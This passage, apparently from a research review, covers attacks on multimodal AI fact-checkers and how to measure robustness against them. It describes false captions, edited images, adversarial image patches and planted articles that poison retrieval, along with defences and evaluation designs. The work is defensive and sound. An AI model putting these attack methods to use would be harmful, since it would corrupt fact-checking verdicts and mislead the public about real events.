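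Some invented figures show how far apart the two arguments are. Suppose an attack deceives the text check on 40% of false posts and the image check on 30%, and the failures are independent. If the system approves a post only when both checks pass it, the attacker's chance of success is

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12,

or 12%. If either check is enough for approval, the attacker fails only when both checks hold, so the chance of success is

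1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58,

or 58%. A text-only checker would have approved 40% of the posts. Adding the same image check therefore makes the system much safer under one rule and considerably less safe under the other.

The stricter rule, which approves a post only if both checks do, helps attackers who want a true post rejected, because they have to fool only one check. With the same failure rates, they would succeed 58% of the time. A system could limit both kinds of attacker to a 12% success rate by returning "not enough information" whenever the checks disagree. It would then give no verdict on 46% of the posts under attack, which would suit an attacker who only wants to avoid "refuted".

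### Why the channels may fail together

The 12% figure depends on independence. In general,

P(either fails) = P(text fails) + P(image fails) − P(both fail).

When an attacker must deceive both checks, the second check protects less the more often the two fail on the same posts. Suppose the image check fails on half of the posts where the text check has failed, instead of 30% of them. The attacker who must deceive both now succeeds 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and the one who needs to deceive only one succeeds 50% of the time (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2). In the worst case for the stricter rule, the image check fails only on posts where the text check also fails, and the figures become 30% and 40%.

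One reason to expect some overlap is that many systems relate pictures to words through a shared embedding, where an attacker can move an altered picture towards a false caption. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites such attacks, known as "adversarial illusions". The system would treat the agreement between picture and caption as evidence, even though the attacker had manufactured it.

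A second reason is that one model often judges both the text and the images, as in Ullrich and Drchal's system, so a persuasive passage could affect how the model interprets the picture. The text and image evidence can also come from the same source. If an attacker publishes the Westbridge photograph in an article about Norford, a text search and a reverse image search may both return that article.

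Separate image and text searches still seem likely to be more independent than two inputs to one model, because changing a photograph so that an image search misses it does not affect a text search. None of the studies described here measures how often the two searches fail together in a fact-checker.

### One altered input among several

Researchers have tested whether a second modality protects models other than fact-checkers, and have found little evidence that it does. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) reports that a model combining several types of data was as vulnerable to attack as one using a single type.

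Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested the argument more fairly by using three inputs and attacking only one, so that the clean inputs always outnumbered the altered one. The tasks were recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects on roads, and judging sentiment from a speaker's face, voice and words. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. An attack on any single input could make the model fail even though the other two were clean, and a model with three inputs did not necessarily do better than a model with one under the same attack.

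Results for the misinformation detectors described earlier are more mixed. In the 2022 detector test, altering the image alone was enough to make most verdicts wrong. In VLDBench, however, the models' performance fell far more when both modalities changed than when only one did, which suggests that an intact modality may have helped.

Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence. They trained a small network to spot the odd one out among the inputs, and used its output to decide what the main model receives:

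z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + oₖeₖ + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁.

Here k is the number of inputs, oᵢ is the estimated probability that somebody has altered input i, and eᵢ combines all the inputs except input i. The last term covers the case where every input is clean. If the network estimates a high probability that the sound has been altered, the model works almost entirely from the other inputs. Compared with earlier defences, this method improved robustness by 19.7–48.2% on object detection and 7.8–25.2% on action recognition, without reducing performance on clean data. The gain on sentiment analysis, the only task that included text, was 1.6–6.7%.

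A fact-checker could not adopt this defence unchanged. With only a caption and a picture there is no majority, so the system can detect a conflict but can't tell which input is wrong. More importantly, the conflict between the caption and the photograph's history is what exposes the Norford post. A system that discarded whichever input disagreed with the rest might discard the 2019 date and approve the post.

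### QIMG-7

*Trust Before Fusion* describes QIMG-7, a July 2026 test that is the most detailed recent experiment on polluted text and pictures together. The test covers question answering, not fact-checking, and assumes that the attacker has already got the system to retrieve the false evidence.

The researchers took 110 factual questions from four existing datasets, such as a request for a short biography or for information about the Palace of Versailles. With each question, the model receives five passages of text and one picture with its caption. The text is either clean or polluted. The picture is either clean or polluted in one of seven ways:

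- a false caption on an unchanged picture
- a picture taken from a different question
- an edited scene with a wrong person, object or place
- false words written into the picture
- a small patch designed to mislead an image encoder
- a blend with another picture
- the visual style of another picture

Each question was tested under 16 conditions, combining two states of text with eight of pictures, for a total of 1,760 cases. A language model polluted the text by rewriting each passage to include at least two false facts. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with clean reference evidence. An answer scored 1 if the evidence supported it, 0.5 if the evidence partly supported it, 0.25 if the case was uncertain and 0 if it was unsupported.

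When GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers, polluting the text lowered average support from 0.908 to 0.490. The model scored 0.768 with no evidence, so the polluted evidence was considerably worse than none. Three other models, all small or old by 2026, also lost a lot of support.

Polluting only the picture had almost no effect on average:

| Text | Picture | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.904 |
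| Clean | Polluted | 0.908 |
| Polluted | Clean | 0.479 |

The last row counts against the protection argument, because false text still misled the model when the picture was genuine. The model did slightly better on polluted text with a picture than without one (where support was 0.430), which is a small sign of protection. But genuine pictures helped no more than polluted ones, so this benefit, if real, probably didn't come from pictures contradicting the text.

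These results may understate the harm false pictures can do, because the setting is built around text and the questions rarely depend on what a picture shows. The model also apparently received five false passages in the polluted-text conditions but never more than one false picture. Some of the pictures were weak attacks. When two members of the research team reviewed 56 of them, each found only 66.1% visually plausible. One judged that 73.2% introduced a false fact, and the other 82.1%. Vis-Poison got much larger effects from pictures by asking about the detail it had edited.

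False words in an image can mislead a model when the retrieved text is mostly irrelevant, as in one case from QIMG-7. The model was asked for a biography of William Post, and it repeated the image's false claims that he invented the microwave oven and died at 85 in New York City. An average over questions with good text hides such failures, which may be more common in fact-checking, where a search often finds little text about a particular photograph.

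### When a picture adds nothing

If a picture doesn't help the checker to reach the right verdict, leaving it out closes one way in at no cost. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, a study from April 2026, tested how often pictures help. It used MOCHEG, a dataset of written claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, and gave each model the text evidence that the human fact-checkers had used. The models then judged the same claims with a picture added, either one from the fact-check or one that a search had retrieved:

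| Model | Text only (%) | With the fact-checkers' picture (%) | With a retrieved picture (%) | Best choice for each claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9 | 50.6 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.2-V | 49.6 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 69.2 |

Adding a picture lowered accuracy in every case, though often by less than a point. The last column counts a claim as correct if any of the three versions gave the right verdict. The study treats this score as the most that a perfect choice of evidence could achieve. This score exaggerates the value of choosing evidence well, because taking the best of three attempts with hindsight would raise accuracy even if the pictures had only random effects.

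The researchers then looked at 112 claims for which adding a picture had changed whether GPT-4o was right. The pictures had corrected 51 verdicts and spoiled 61. Two annotators judged 32 of the pictures necessary and the other 80 unnecessary because they repeated the text or showed something irrelevant, such as a portrait. Necessary pictures were more often associated with corrected verdicts. One necessary picture came with a claim that a mayor in *The Simpsons* announces from the Bahamas that he has cancelled his holiday there. The text evidence was about a real mayor in Texas, so only the picture could settle the claim.

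AMuFC uses one vision-language model to write an assessment of whether the picture is needed and another to give the verdict. With retrieved evidence, it was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% without the assessment. Simply removing the pictures that the first model considered unnecessary raised accuracy only to 49.2%, so most of the gain came from the written assessment.

These experiments involve no attacker, but they suggest that using pictures to check written claims often adds risk for little or no benefit. A system could reduce that risk by consulting pictures only when the text is not enough to judge the claim, although an attacker might then try to make the first model classify a false picture as necessary. This would help less with the Norford post, because the picture is part of the claim and the checker has to examine it.

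### What the defences can stop

#### Judging the sources separately

*Trust Before Fusion* tests several ways of deciding which evidence to trust. The system first writes three answers: one from memory, one from the text alone, and one from the text and picture together. Field-Selector then has a model rate the reliability of the text and the picture and choose an answer. The model receives the picture's caption and title but not the picture. If it rates the text as weak, suspicious or conflicting, the system always uses the answer from memory. A simpler method, TextTrust, ignores the picture. It uses the text-only answer if the text looks trustworthy and the answer from memory if it doesn't.

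| Method | Clean text | Polluted text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Answer from text and picture | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Answer most similar to the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

Field-Selector has the best average, but its lead over TextTrust is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.036). TextTrust also costs about a fifth as much to run. Field-Selector hardly used the pictures. It chose the answer based on both text and picture in 6.0% of cases with clean text and in none with polluted text.

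Choosing the answer most similar to the other two did not help at all. This is probably another failure of independence, because two of the three answers drew on the same false passages.

Judging sources separately can block evidence that looks unreliable. The polluted passages in QIMG-7 may have been fairly easy to recognise, since the language model rewrote each one separately and their false facts may often have disagreed. Fact2Fiction plants false answers that agree with one another, and even the best defence in that study removed less than half of the attack's success. Judging sources separately also depends on the model used as the judge. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Field-Selector reduced support under polluted text from 0.376 to 0.255.

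A larger problem is what a fact-checker does after rejecting the evidence. Falling back on memory works in QIMG-7 because the model's memory includes a good deal about Versailles. It would include nothing about last week's flood in Norford, and GPT-4o without search was right on only about a third of the recent claims used to test DEFAME. A fact-checker would usually have to return "not enough information". It could also reject too much. In one QIMG-7 case, a related selector identified a picture's caption as irrelevant, then also discarded useful text about the accounting firm Ernst & Young and gave no answer.

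#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns, so that it gives the right answer despite them. With several modalities, the developer has to decide where to direct those attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that equally strong attacks did very different amounts of damage depending on the modality. They estimate the vulnerability of modality m as

‖∇ₘL‖ × ‖xₘ‖,

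where xₘ is the set of numbers that represents the modality inside the model, and ∇ₘL measures how quickly the model's error grows when those numbers change. Their method, VARMAT, adds a penalty for the second quantity during training, which has the most effect on the modalities where small changes do the most harm.

On a sentiment dataset with video, speech and text, a strong attack reduced an undefended model's accuracy from 77.92% to zero. An existing form of adversarial training kept accuracy at 55.76%, and adding VARMAT raised that to 68.49%. On a dataset of pictures and sounds of digits, the models remained easy to defeat even with VARMAT. In the comparison with the largest gain, robustness rose only from 1.55% to 12.74%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 67.72% to 62.16%.

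None of the three datasets tested involved fact-checking. The attacks changed numbers inside the model instead of the pictures or words that a person could post, so the percentages don't describe what an outsider could achieve. This kind of training is meant to counter small technical changes, and it has no obvious way to stop a false caption or a planted article, because both can be ordinary inputs.

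#### Robust image encoders

Another approach is to protect only the component that turns pictures into vectors. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained CLIP's image encoder so that a slightly altered picture still gets almost the same vector as the original. For a picture x, the training reduces

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and the maximum is over all changes δ below a set size. Because the vectors for ordinary pictures hardly move, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest.

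The researchers tested the new encoder in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with attacks designed to make the model output a particular text, such as a false warning about vaccines. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with the most strongly trained one. The new encoder also withstood altered pictures that they had prepared on a different model, which is closer to what an attacker without access to the target model could do.

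The protection made LLaVA worse at its ordinary work. The first two columns below are averages over four captioning and question-answering tests, and the last is from one of them, which asks about text in pictures:

| Image encoder | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Reading text in ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 37.1 |
| Robust, lighter training | 71.1 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
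| Robust, stronger training | 65.0 | 26.3 | 27.6 |

The last column matters for fact-checking because a sign or a logo may be the best clue to where a photograph came from. In the table, blocking a particular false output is also easier than preserving the correct one. Even with the stronger training, scores on attacked pictures were well under half those on ordinary ones.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) later improved on this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used robust encoders to compare pictures with other pictures, which is closer to a search for earlier copies. In a test of detecting unsafe images by their similarity to known examples, the robust encoder kept 75% accuracy under attack, while the alternatives fell below 40%. It also matched human judgements of similarity better than ordinary CLIP did, so there was no obvious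 trade-off for this task. A fact-checker could use such an encoder to search its own image collection, but it can't change the one inside a commercial search engine.

Malik argues that replacement encoders like Robust CLIP can achieve only limited robustness because they have to stay close to the original encoder. Encoders that were exposed to attacks during large-scale training on images and text did better than replacement encoders when the rest of the model was trained to work with them. Under strong attacks, they scored an average of 28 points higher on a captioning measure and 11.7% higher in question-answering accuracy. Adversarially training a model with an ordinary encoder made the model perform worse both with and without attacks.

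In the same study, a defence that needs much less computation also worked. Randomly changing each picture before the model processed it raised the accuracy of undefended models under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust ones. The attacker knew the model but did not know that the defender would change the pictures. An attacker who knew this might be able to prepare for it.

All of these encoder defences address small changes to pixels. Schlarmann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves the language side undefended. A robust encoder would still read "Norford" on an altered shop sign, because the change is visible and the encoder is supposed to register it.

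#### Provenance records

With a provenance record, a checker doesn't have to infer a picture's history from its appearance. Under C2PA, the best-known standard, a file carries signed information about how it was made and edited. The signature lets software detect later changes to the file or the record. If the Westbridge photographer's camera had signed the picture in 2019, and the copy in the Norford post still carried that record, a checker could find the date without a search. A disguised copy or a page with a false date would then help an attacker much less.

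An attacker can usually remove a picture's signed provenance record, for instance by taking a screenshot. As long as many genuine pictures have no record, a missing one is weak evidence of fakery, and a checker that rejected every unsigned picture would reject many true posts. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file, but it doesn't guarantee that the content is true. The checker still has to decide whether to trust the signer, and someone could use a signing camera to photograph a printed fake.

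The record also describes only the file, so a signed photograph of Westbridge remains genuine when someone later captions it as Norford. If the checker treats a valid signature as a reason to believe the whole post, the record could help the attacker. The record is useful only if the system compares its date and place with the claim, and some records may not include a place.

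## How to measure robustness to cross-modal attacks

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a fact-checker's robustness to attacks on text and images together. Liu and colleagues point out that even attacks on written claims lack a common framework with standard models, measures and limits on what the attacker may change. Jiang and colleagues found no consensus on what adversarial robustness means for general models that accept several modalities. Most parts of a good test do exist, but they are scattered across research on text fact-checking, image classifiers and question answering.

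### Four versions of every claim

Testers need to define a threat model before they choose any attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For the Norford post, the threat model might be an attacker who wants the verdict "supported", can edit the caption and the photograph but cannot publish web pages, and may submit 20 trial versions to the checker. The number of trials matters because an attacker who keeps the best of 20 attempts will do better than one who gets a single attempt. If a developer claims only that the checker resists this attacker, a successful attack that uses a planted article doesn't disprove the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use.

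The researcher then fixes the evidence that the system can search and runs every claim in four versions. An invented test of 200 claims might give these results:

| Version | The Norford post | Correct verdicts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Original caption and photograph | 170 | 85 |
| Text changed | Reworded caption | 120 | 60 |
| Image changed | "Norford" written on a shop sign | 156 | 78 |
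| Both changed | Reworded caption and altered sign | 80 | 40 |

To test whether the two changes interact, the joint attack must reuse the exact caption and picture from the two single-modality attacks. If it used a better caption, a drop in accuracy might come from the caption rather than the combination. However, half of a coordinated attack may be weak by itself, so this design can make single-modality attacks look weaker than they are. The researcher should therefore also compare the joint attack with the best available text-only and image-only attacks, using the same number of trials, to see whether an attacker gains anything by changing both.

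The system should be tested on all four versions of all 200 claims, including the 30 it got wrong at the start, which an attack success rate leaves out. Verdicts vary between runs, so keeping only the claims it first got right would make some ordinary variation look like damage from the attack. Running the unchanged version several times shows how large this effect is. He et al. used at least five trials for their significance tests, and Qazi et al. repeated their tests of defences with five random seeds.

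### What to count

The attack success rate counts only the verdicts the attacker wanted, so a full report needs other measures beside it.

Robust accuracy is the share of all claims that the system judges correctly under attack, which is 40% in the invented test if the joint attack is the only one considered. When a researcher tries several attacks, a claim should count as robust only if the right verdict survives all of them:

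robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ rᵢ(a),

where n is the number of claims and rᵢ(a) is 1 if the verdict on claim i is right under attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, recommends this approach of taking the best attack on each example. Suppose 10 of the 80 claims that survive the joint attack fail when only the text changes. Robust accuracy against both attacks is then 70 out of 200, or 35%. Even that is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it.

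The system fail rate described earlier counts any wrong verdict, including a wrong "not enough information". If the joint attack doesn't correct any verdicts that were initially wrong, it breaks 90 of the 170 initially correct claims, or 53%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 60%. If the attack accidentally corrects a few verdicts, it must have broken more than 90 claims, so the researcher should compare verdicts claim by claim instead of subtracting the totals.

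If the attacker plants evidence, the test should also report the planted share:

planted share = planted items retrieved / all items retrieved.

Measuring both the share of retrieved text that was planted and the number of verdicts reversed helps to separate retrieval from persuasion. When He and colleagues planted about eight items per claim, the false text made up 64.8% of what the fact-checker DEFAME retrieved under the Fact2Fiction attack and 65.6% under the older PoisonedRAG attack. Fact2Fiction still reversed more verdicts, probably because of the content of its text.

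### Whether the two changes do more together

The four accuracies give a simple measure of interaction:

I = A(none) − A(text) − A(image) + A(both).

In the invented test, this is 85 − 60 − 78 + 40 = −13 points. Changing the text alone lowers accuracy by 25 points, and changing the image alone lowers it by 7. If those effects added together, accuracy with both changes would be 53%. It is 40%, which is 13 points lower.

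The text change made 50 of the 170 initially correct verdicts wrong, and the image change made 14 wrong, so at least 106 stayed correct under each change alone. Only 80 stayed correct when both changes were applied together. Again assuming that no wrong verdict becomes right, at least 26 verdicts must have stayed correct under each change alone but become wrong under the two combined.

Using the same claims throughout makes this estimate much more precise. With a different set of 200 claims in each condition, the 95% interval for the 13-point excess would run from about 1 to 25 points. With the same 200 claims, it would be about 8 to 18 points if the text and image changes broke entirely different claims, or 6 to 20 if they overlapped as much as possible. (This assumes that a claim that fails under one change also fails under both.)

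Percentage points are not the only reasonable scale. If the text change had cut accuracy from 85% to 40% and the image change had cut it to 30%, adding the effects would predict an accuracy of −15%, which is impossible. The log-odds scale avoids this by working with the ratio of right to wrong verdicts. The unchanged ratio here is 85 to 15, or 5.67. The text change multiplies it by 0.265 and the image change by 0.626, so the predicted ratio with both is

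5.67 × 0.265 × 0.626 ≈ 0.94,

which is an accuracy of about 48%. On this scale the excess is about 8 points, smaller than 13 but in the same direction. The scales don't always agree. Had accuracy with both changes been 50%, the combination would have looked slightly worse than expected in percentage points and slightly better in log-odds. A result that depends on the scale is weak evidence of interaction, and publishing all four accuracies lets readers check.

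An interaction also doesn't prove that an attack is cross-modal, because an intact picture can make up for a damaged caption until someone damages the picture too, as may have happened in VLDBench. And the altered shop sign could be cross-modal yet show no interaction with the caption's wording. A more direct check is to write an unrelated city's name on the sign in another version of the photograph. If the checker approves the Norford post just as often with the unrelated name, the sign isn't working by confirming the caption.

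### Where the failure began

A wrong verdict can begin with a badly extracted claim, a search that misses the right page, a summary that omits it, or a model that reads it and draws the wrong conclusion. Researchers should save the system's output at each of these steps and compare it with the output from a run on the unaltered input. The comparison shows where the two runs first differ, but that difference may not have caused the wrong verdict, because language models vary their search queries even when the input is the same.

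A better test is to give the verdict model the altered post with the evidence retrieved for the original post. If the verdict is correct again, the attack probably worked by disrupting the search. If it is still wrong, the altered post can mislead the model even when it has the right evidence. For the Norford post, this test would show whether the picture kept the search from finding the 2019 page or made the model ignore it.

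The researcher should score the evidence as well as the verdict, as Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues did in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). Liu and colleagues report two attacks on text fact-checkers after which retrieval failed completely and the combined score fell to zero. The labels were correct, so accuracy alone would not have shown the failure.

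The same records help explain what a defence does. The similarity filter that He and colleagues tested on DEFAME cut the planted share under PoisonedRAG from 65.6% to 13.4%. An evidence swap could show whether the remaining wrong verdicts occurred because the filter had also removed genuine evidence.

### Freezing the web

Experiments that use live search are hard to repeat because the results change, and a stored collection avoids this problem. Cao and colleagues released a stored collection for the AVerImaTeC task to imitate open-web search without the cost of paid search services. Schlichtkrull and colleagues let participants choose between a stored collection and a search engine.

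A collection built for ordinary fact-checking isn't quite enough for testing attacks on pictures. If it stores only a list of reverse image search results for each original photograph, the list will still point to the 2019 page after an attacker has altered the photograph beyond recognition. The researcher would then record the attack as a failure even though the system had never searched for the altered picture. To avoid this, the researcher has to freeze the collection and the search software, so that each altered picture or caption produces its own results. The researcher also has to freeze the model versions, as far as the companies that run them allow.

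Using a frozen collection makes the test repeatable but somewhat less realistic. The collection can't show whether a search engine would index a planted page or rank it highly, and it may hold nothing relevant to a query its builders did not expect. A small live test, on 20 claims for example, would give some idea of the difference. It should change only the posts, because planting pages on the public web could mislead people outside the experiment.

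### Whether the altered post is still false

People should judge each altered post afresh, because an attack succeeds only if the system is wrong about the altered version. Annotators should see the genuine evidence but not know what the attacker changed. They would answer separate questions about whether the post is true, whether an ordinary reader would find it credible, and whether the picture is authentic.

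Labeling truth and authenticity separately lets a researcher score a true report with a generated photograph under either convention. This would have avoided much of the difficulty with DriftBench. The credibility question excludes attacks that merely produce nonsense. Similarly, Liu and colleagues require attacks to preserve fluency so that a failure reflects bad reasoning and not just sensitivity to noise.

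*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) describes a contest between builders and attackers of text systems. The attackers' labels had no outside validation, and the organisers found some of them questionable. They recommended adding such validation, perhaps only for disputed examples to save money. Checking only disputed examples would bias a robustness test, however. Disputes arise mainly where a system appears to have failed, so annotators would remove results wrongly recorded as failures but miss those wrongly recorded as successes. Validating a random sample of the undisputed examples as well would correct for this.

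*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) describes a 2019 contest that scored attacks on both the errors they caused and the validity of their claims. An attack's "potency" was the average error rate it caused across all the systems. The organisers multiplied this by the share of the attacker's claims that they accepted as grammatical and correctly labelled to get an adjusted score. An attack that caused errors on 80% of its accepted claims, but had a quarter of its claims rejected, would score 60%. *DeSePtion* (2020) reports one team's results from that contest. The team's claims that required several steps of reasoning about dates had a potency of 98%, and the team came second overall on the adjusted score.

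If annotators reject one version of a claim in the four-condition test, the researcher should drop all four versions. Otherwise the accuracies would come from different sets of claims, and the interaction formula would not be valid.

#### Harmless changes as controls

Social networks compress and resize pictures, and people crop them for innocent reasons. A test should include these changes and neutral rewordings of the caption as controls, to show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the attacker's choices. If compression alone lowered accuracy in the invented test from 85% to 82%, then at most 4 of the 7 points lost to the altered image would be due to the attack. Annotators have to check the controls too, since a crop that removes a shop sign may remove the best clue to the location.

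Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat natural and adversarial changes as separate criteria in their review of deepfake detection, *Unmasking Synthetic Realities in Generative AI*. By their count, none of seven earlier reviews covered natural changes fully. They also found that researchers had not tested detectors enough against deliberate evasion, so a high score on clean data may be weak evidence of robustness to either kind of change.

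Defences also need to be tested on clean evidence, because the operator of a fact-checker doesn't know when an attack is under way. Qazi and colleagues' defence, GLAD, removes retrieved sentences that fit poorly with the others in meaning and vocabulary. They tested it on both clean and contaminated evidence. On clean evidence, it changed F1 by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs.

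They also measured how much of the damage it repaired:

recovery = (F1 defended − F1 contaminated) / (F1 clean − F1 contaminated).

On a dataset with six degrees of truth, one search model scored 0.271 when clean, 0.140 when contaminated and 0.236 with GLAD, which recovered 73% of the loss. On a three-label dataset, the recovery rate was 139% because the defended score of 0.570 was slightly above the clean score of 0.556. Contamination had lowered the score by only 0.037 there, so random variation between runs had a large effect on the ratio. Recovery rates are therefore hard to interpret unless contamination lowers the score substantially.

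### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops an old attack may not stop an attacker who has studied the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against attackers who don't know about the defence to be a bare minimum. They argue that once the defence is complete, its developers should ask what attacks could defeat it and then try them. *Obfuscated Gradients* adds that if the developers change the defence after the test, the attacker is allowed to respond to the new version.

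Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would look for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

Even researchers who try to adapt their attacks to a defence often don't go far enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that this kind of evaluation can't be automated. These were general machine-learning defences, not fact-checkers, but there is little reason to expect fact-checking researchers to find the task easier.

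Qazi and colleagues found that a defence for text fact-checking can miss attacks it was not built for. An older defence, RAGDefender, had a reported detection accuracy of 94% against the attacks it was designed to stop, but it caught only 27–38% of their fluent false sentences. In one setting, the fact-checker did worse with RAGDefender than with no defence. GLAD caught 70–86%. However, the sentences in that test were generated without knowledge of GLAD, which the researchers acknowledge is the easier setting, so GLAD could also do worse against new attacks.

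An evaluation can assume that attackers know the defence and still let the defender keep some secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random choice of the fact-checker's sub-questions for each run might qualify. A fixed list of trusted websites probably would not, because the system's justifications would gradually reveal which sites it cites.

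### How existing tests compare

*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) tests models by changing both a picture and a question. The attack used a substitute model trained to represent the two together, and received no feedback from the three older models it was tested on, ViLT, BLIP and GIT. On a set of questions about pictures, the joint attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on ViLT and 91.0% on BLIP.

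It is mainly a joint attack and doesn't provide the rest of an evaluation. The models answer questions or reason about pictures without searching for evidence. Success means that the answer changed, and software, not people, judged whether the altered question kept its meaning. The comparison with single-modality attacks also can't show an interaction, because those attacks use different methods:

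| Model and task | Best image-only attack (%) | Best text-only attack (%) | Coordinated attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, questions about pictures | 65.20 | 17.24 | 94.3 |
| BLIP, questions about pictures | 25.04 | 21.04 | 91.0 |
| ViLT, visual reasoning | 52.17 | 32.18 | 73.32 |
| BLIP, visual reasoning | 27.16 | 33.8 | 58.45 |

In the top two rows, the coordinated attack's effect exceeds the sum of the others, and in the bottom two it falls short. Neither pattern is very informative without results for the coordinated attack's altered pictures paired with the original questions, and for its altered questions paired with the original pictures.

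Earlier experiments have similar gaps. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers of hateful memes. Image attacks caused errors in 45% of cases on average, text attacks in 30%, and combined attacks in up to 73%. Subtracting the averages from the combined figure would be meaningless because that figure is a maximum. In the 2022 test of fake-news detectors, Chen and colleagues paired 1,000 altered pictures with clean text, and altered text with clean pictures, which is the right design for the two middle conditions. QIMG-7, the question-answering test described earlier, comes closest to covering all four conditions because it crosses clean and polluted text with clean and polluted pictures.

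The fact-checking studies have other strengths. The study by He and colleagues used complete fact-checkers, a frozen collection and all the main attack measures, but no pictures. Qazi and colleagues included repeated runs and a clean-data control, also only for text. Cao and colleagues' collection includes pictures, but their task had no attacker. A researcher could build most of the four-condition test by combining these elements. Human validation would probably be the most expensive part to add.

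### What video adds

For video, "image changed" covers at least three kinds of change. An attacker can alter the frames, the speech, or the timing, by cutting shots, reordering them or shifting the sound against the picture. Testing every combination of these with the caption would take 16 versions of each claim. For 200 claims, that is 3,200 runs, or about two weeks at six minutes each. A faster plan is to keep the four conditions, making all the video changes together, and then test frames, speech and timing separately only for the claims that fail.

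Researchers must record which frames and words reached the model. If a checker samples 16 frames and misses an inserted shot, its correct verdict reflects lucky sampling, not resistance to the attack. Repeating the run with slightly different sampling times would reveal this. For speech, they should save the transcript and note whether the system also processed the audio, since a transcript can't reveal a cloned voice.

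The controls also differ. Re-encoding the file, changing the volume or trimming a silent second should not change the verdict. Reordering two shots might look just as minor but can reverse cause and effect, so annotators need to watch the whole clip with sound.

Existing attack research is less useful here. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge attacks by how often they succeed, how hard they are to perceive and the resources they require. These measures are worth reporting for video, but only three of the 25 entries in their table of adversarial attacks involve video, while 16 concern speech recognition.

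### Publishing the results

Readers need enough detail to check a result, but publishing an optimised picture or a ready-made set of false pages could help someone attack a working system. Qazi and colleagues released over 58,000 false sentences with the label "ADVERSARIAL" under a non-commercial licence, for defensive research only. The label helps honest researchers avoid mixing the sentences into genuine evidence, but anyone can copy a sentence without it. The risk is fairly small here because the sentences concern old benchmark claims, but it would be larger for altered pictures that work on many posts.

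A researcher can publish much of what a reader needs with little risk: the threat model, the model versions and dates, the annotators' instructions, and a table showing whether each claim's verdict was right in each of the four conditions. Anyone could recompute the robust accuracy, the interaction and their intervals from that table alone. The researcher can share the altered files, the prompts that produced them and the attack settings with other researchers on request. If the test reveals a weakness in a deployed fact-checker, the researcher should tell its operator before publication and allow time to respond.
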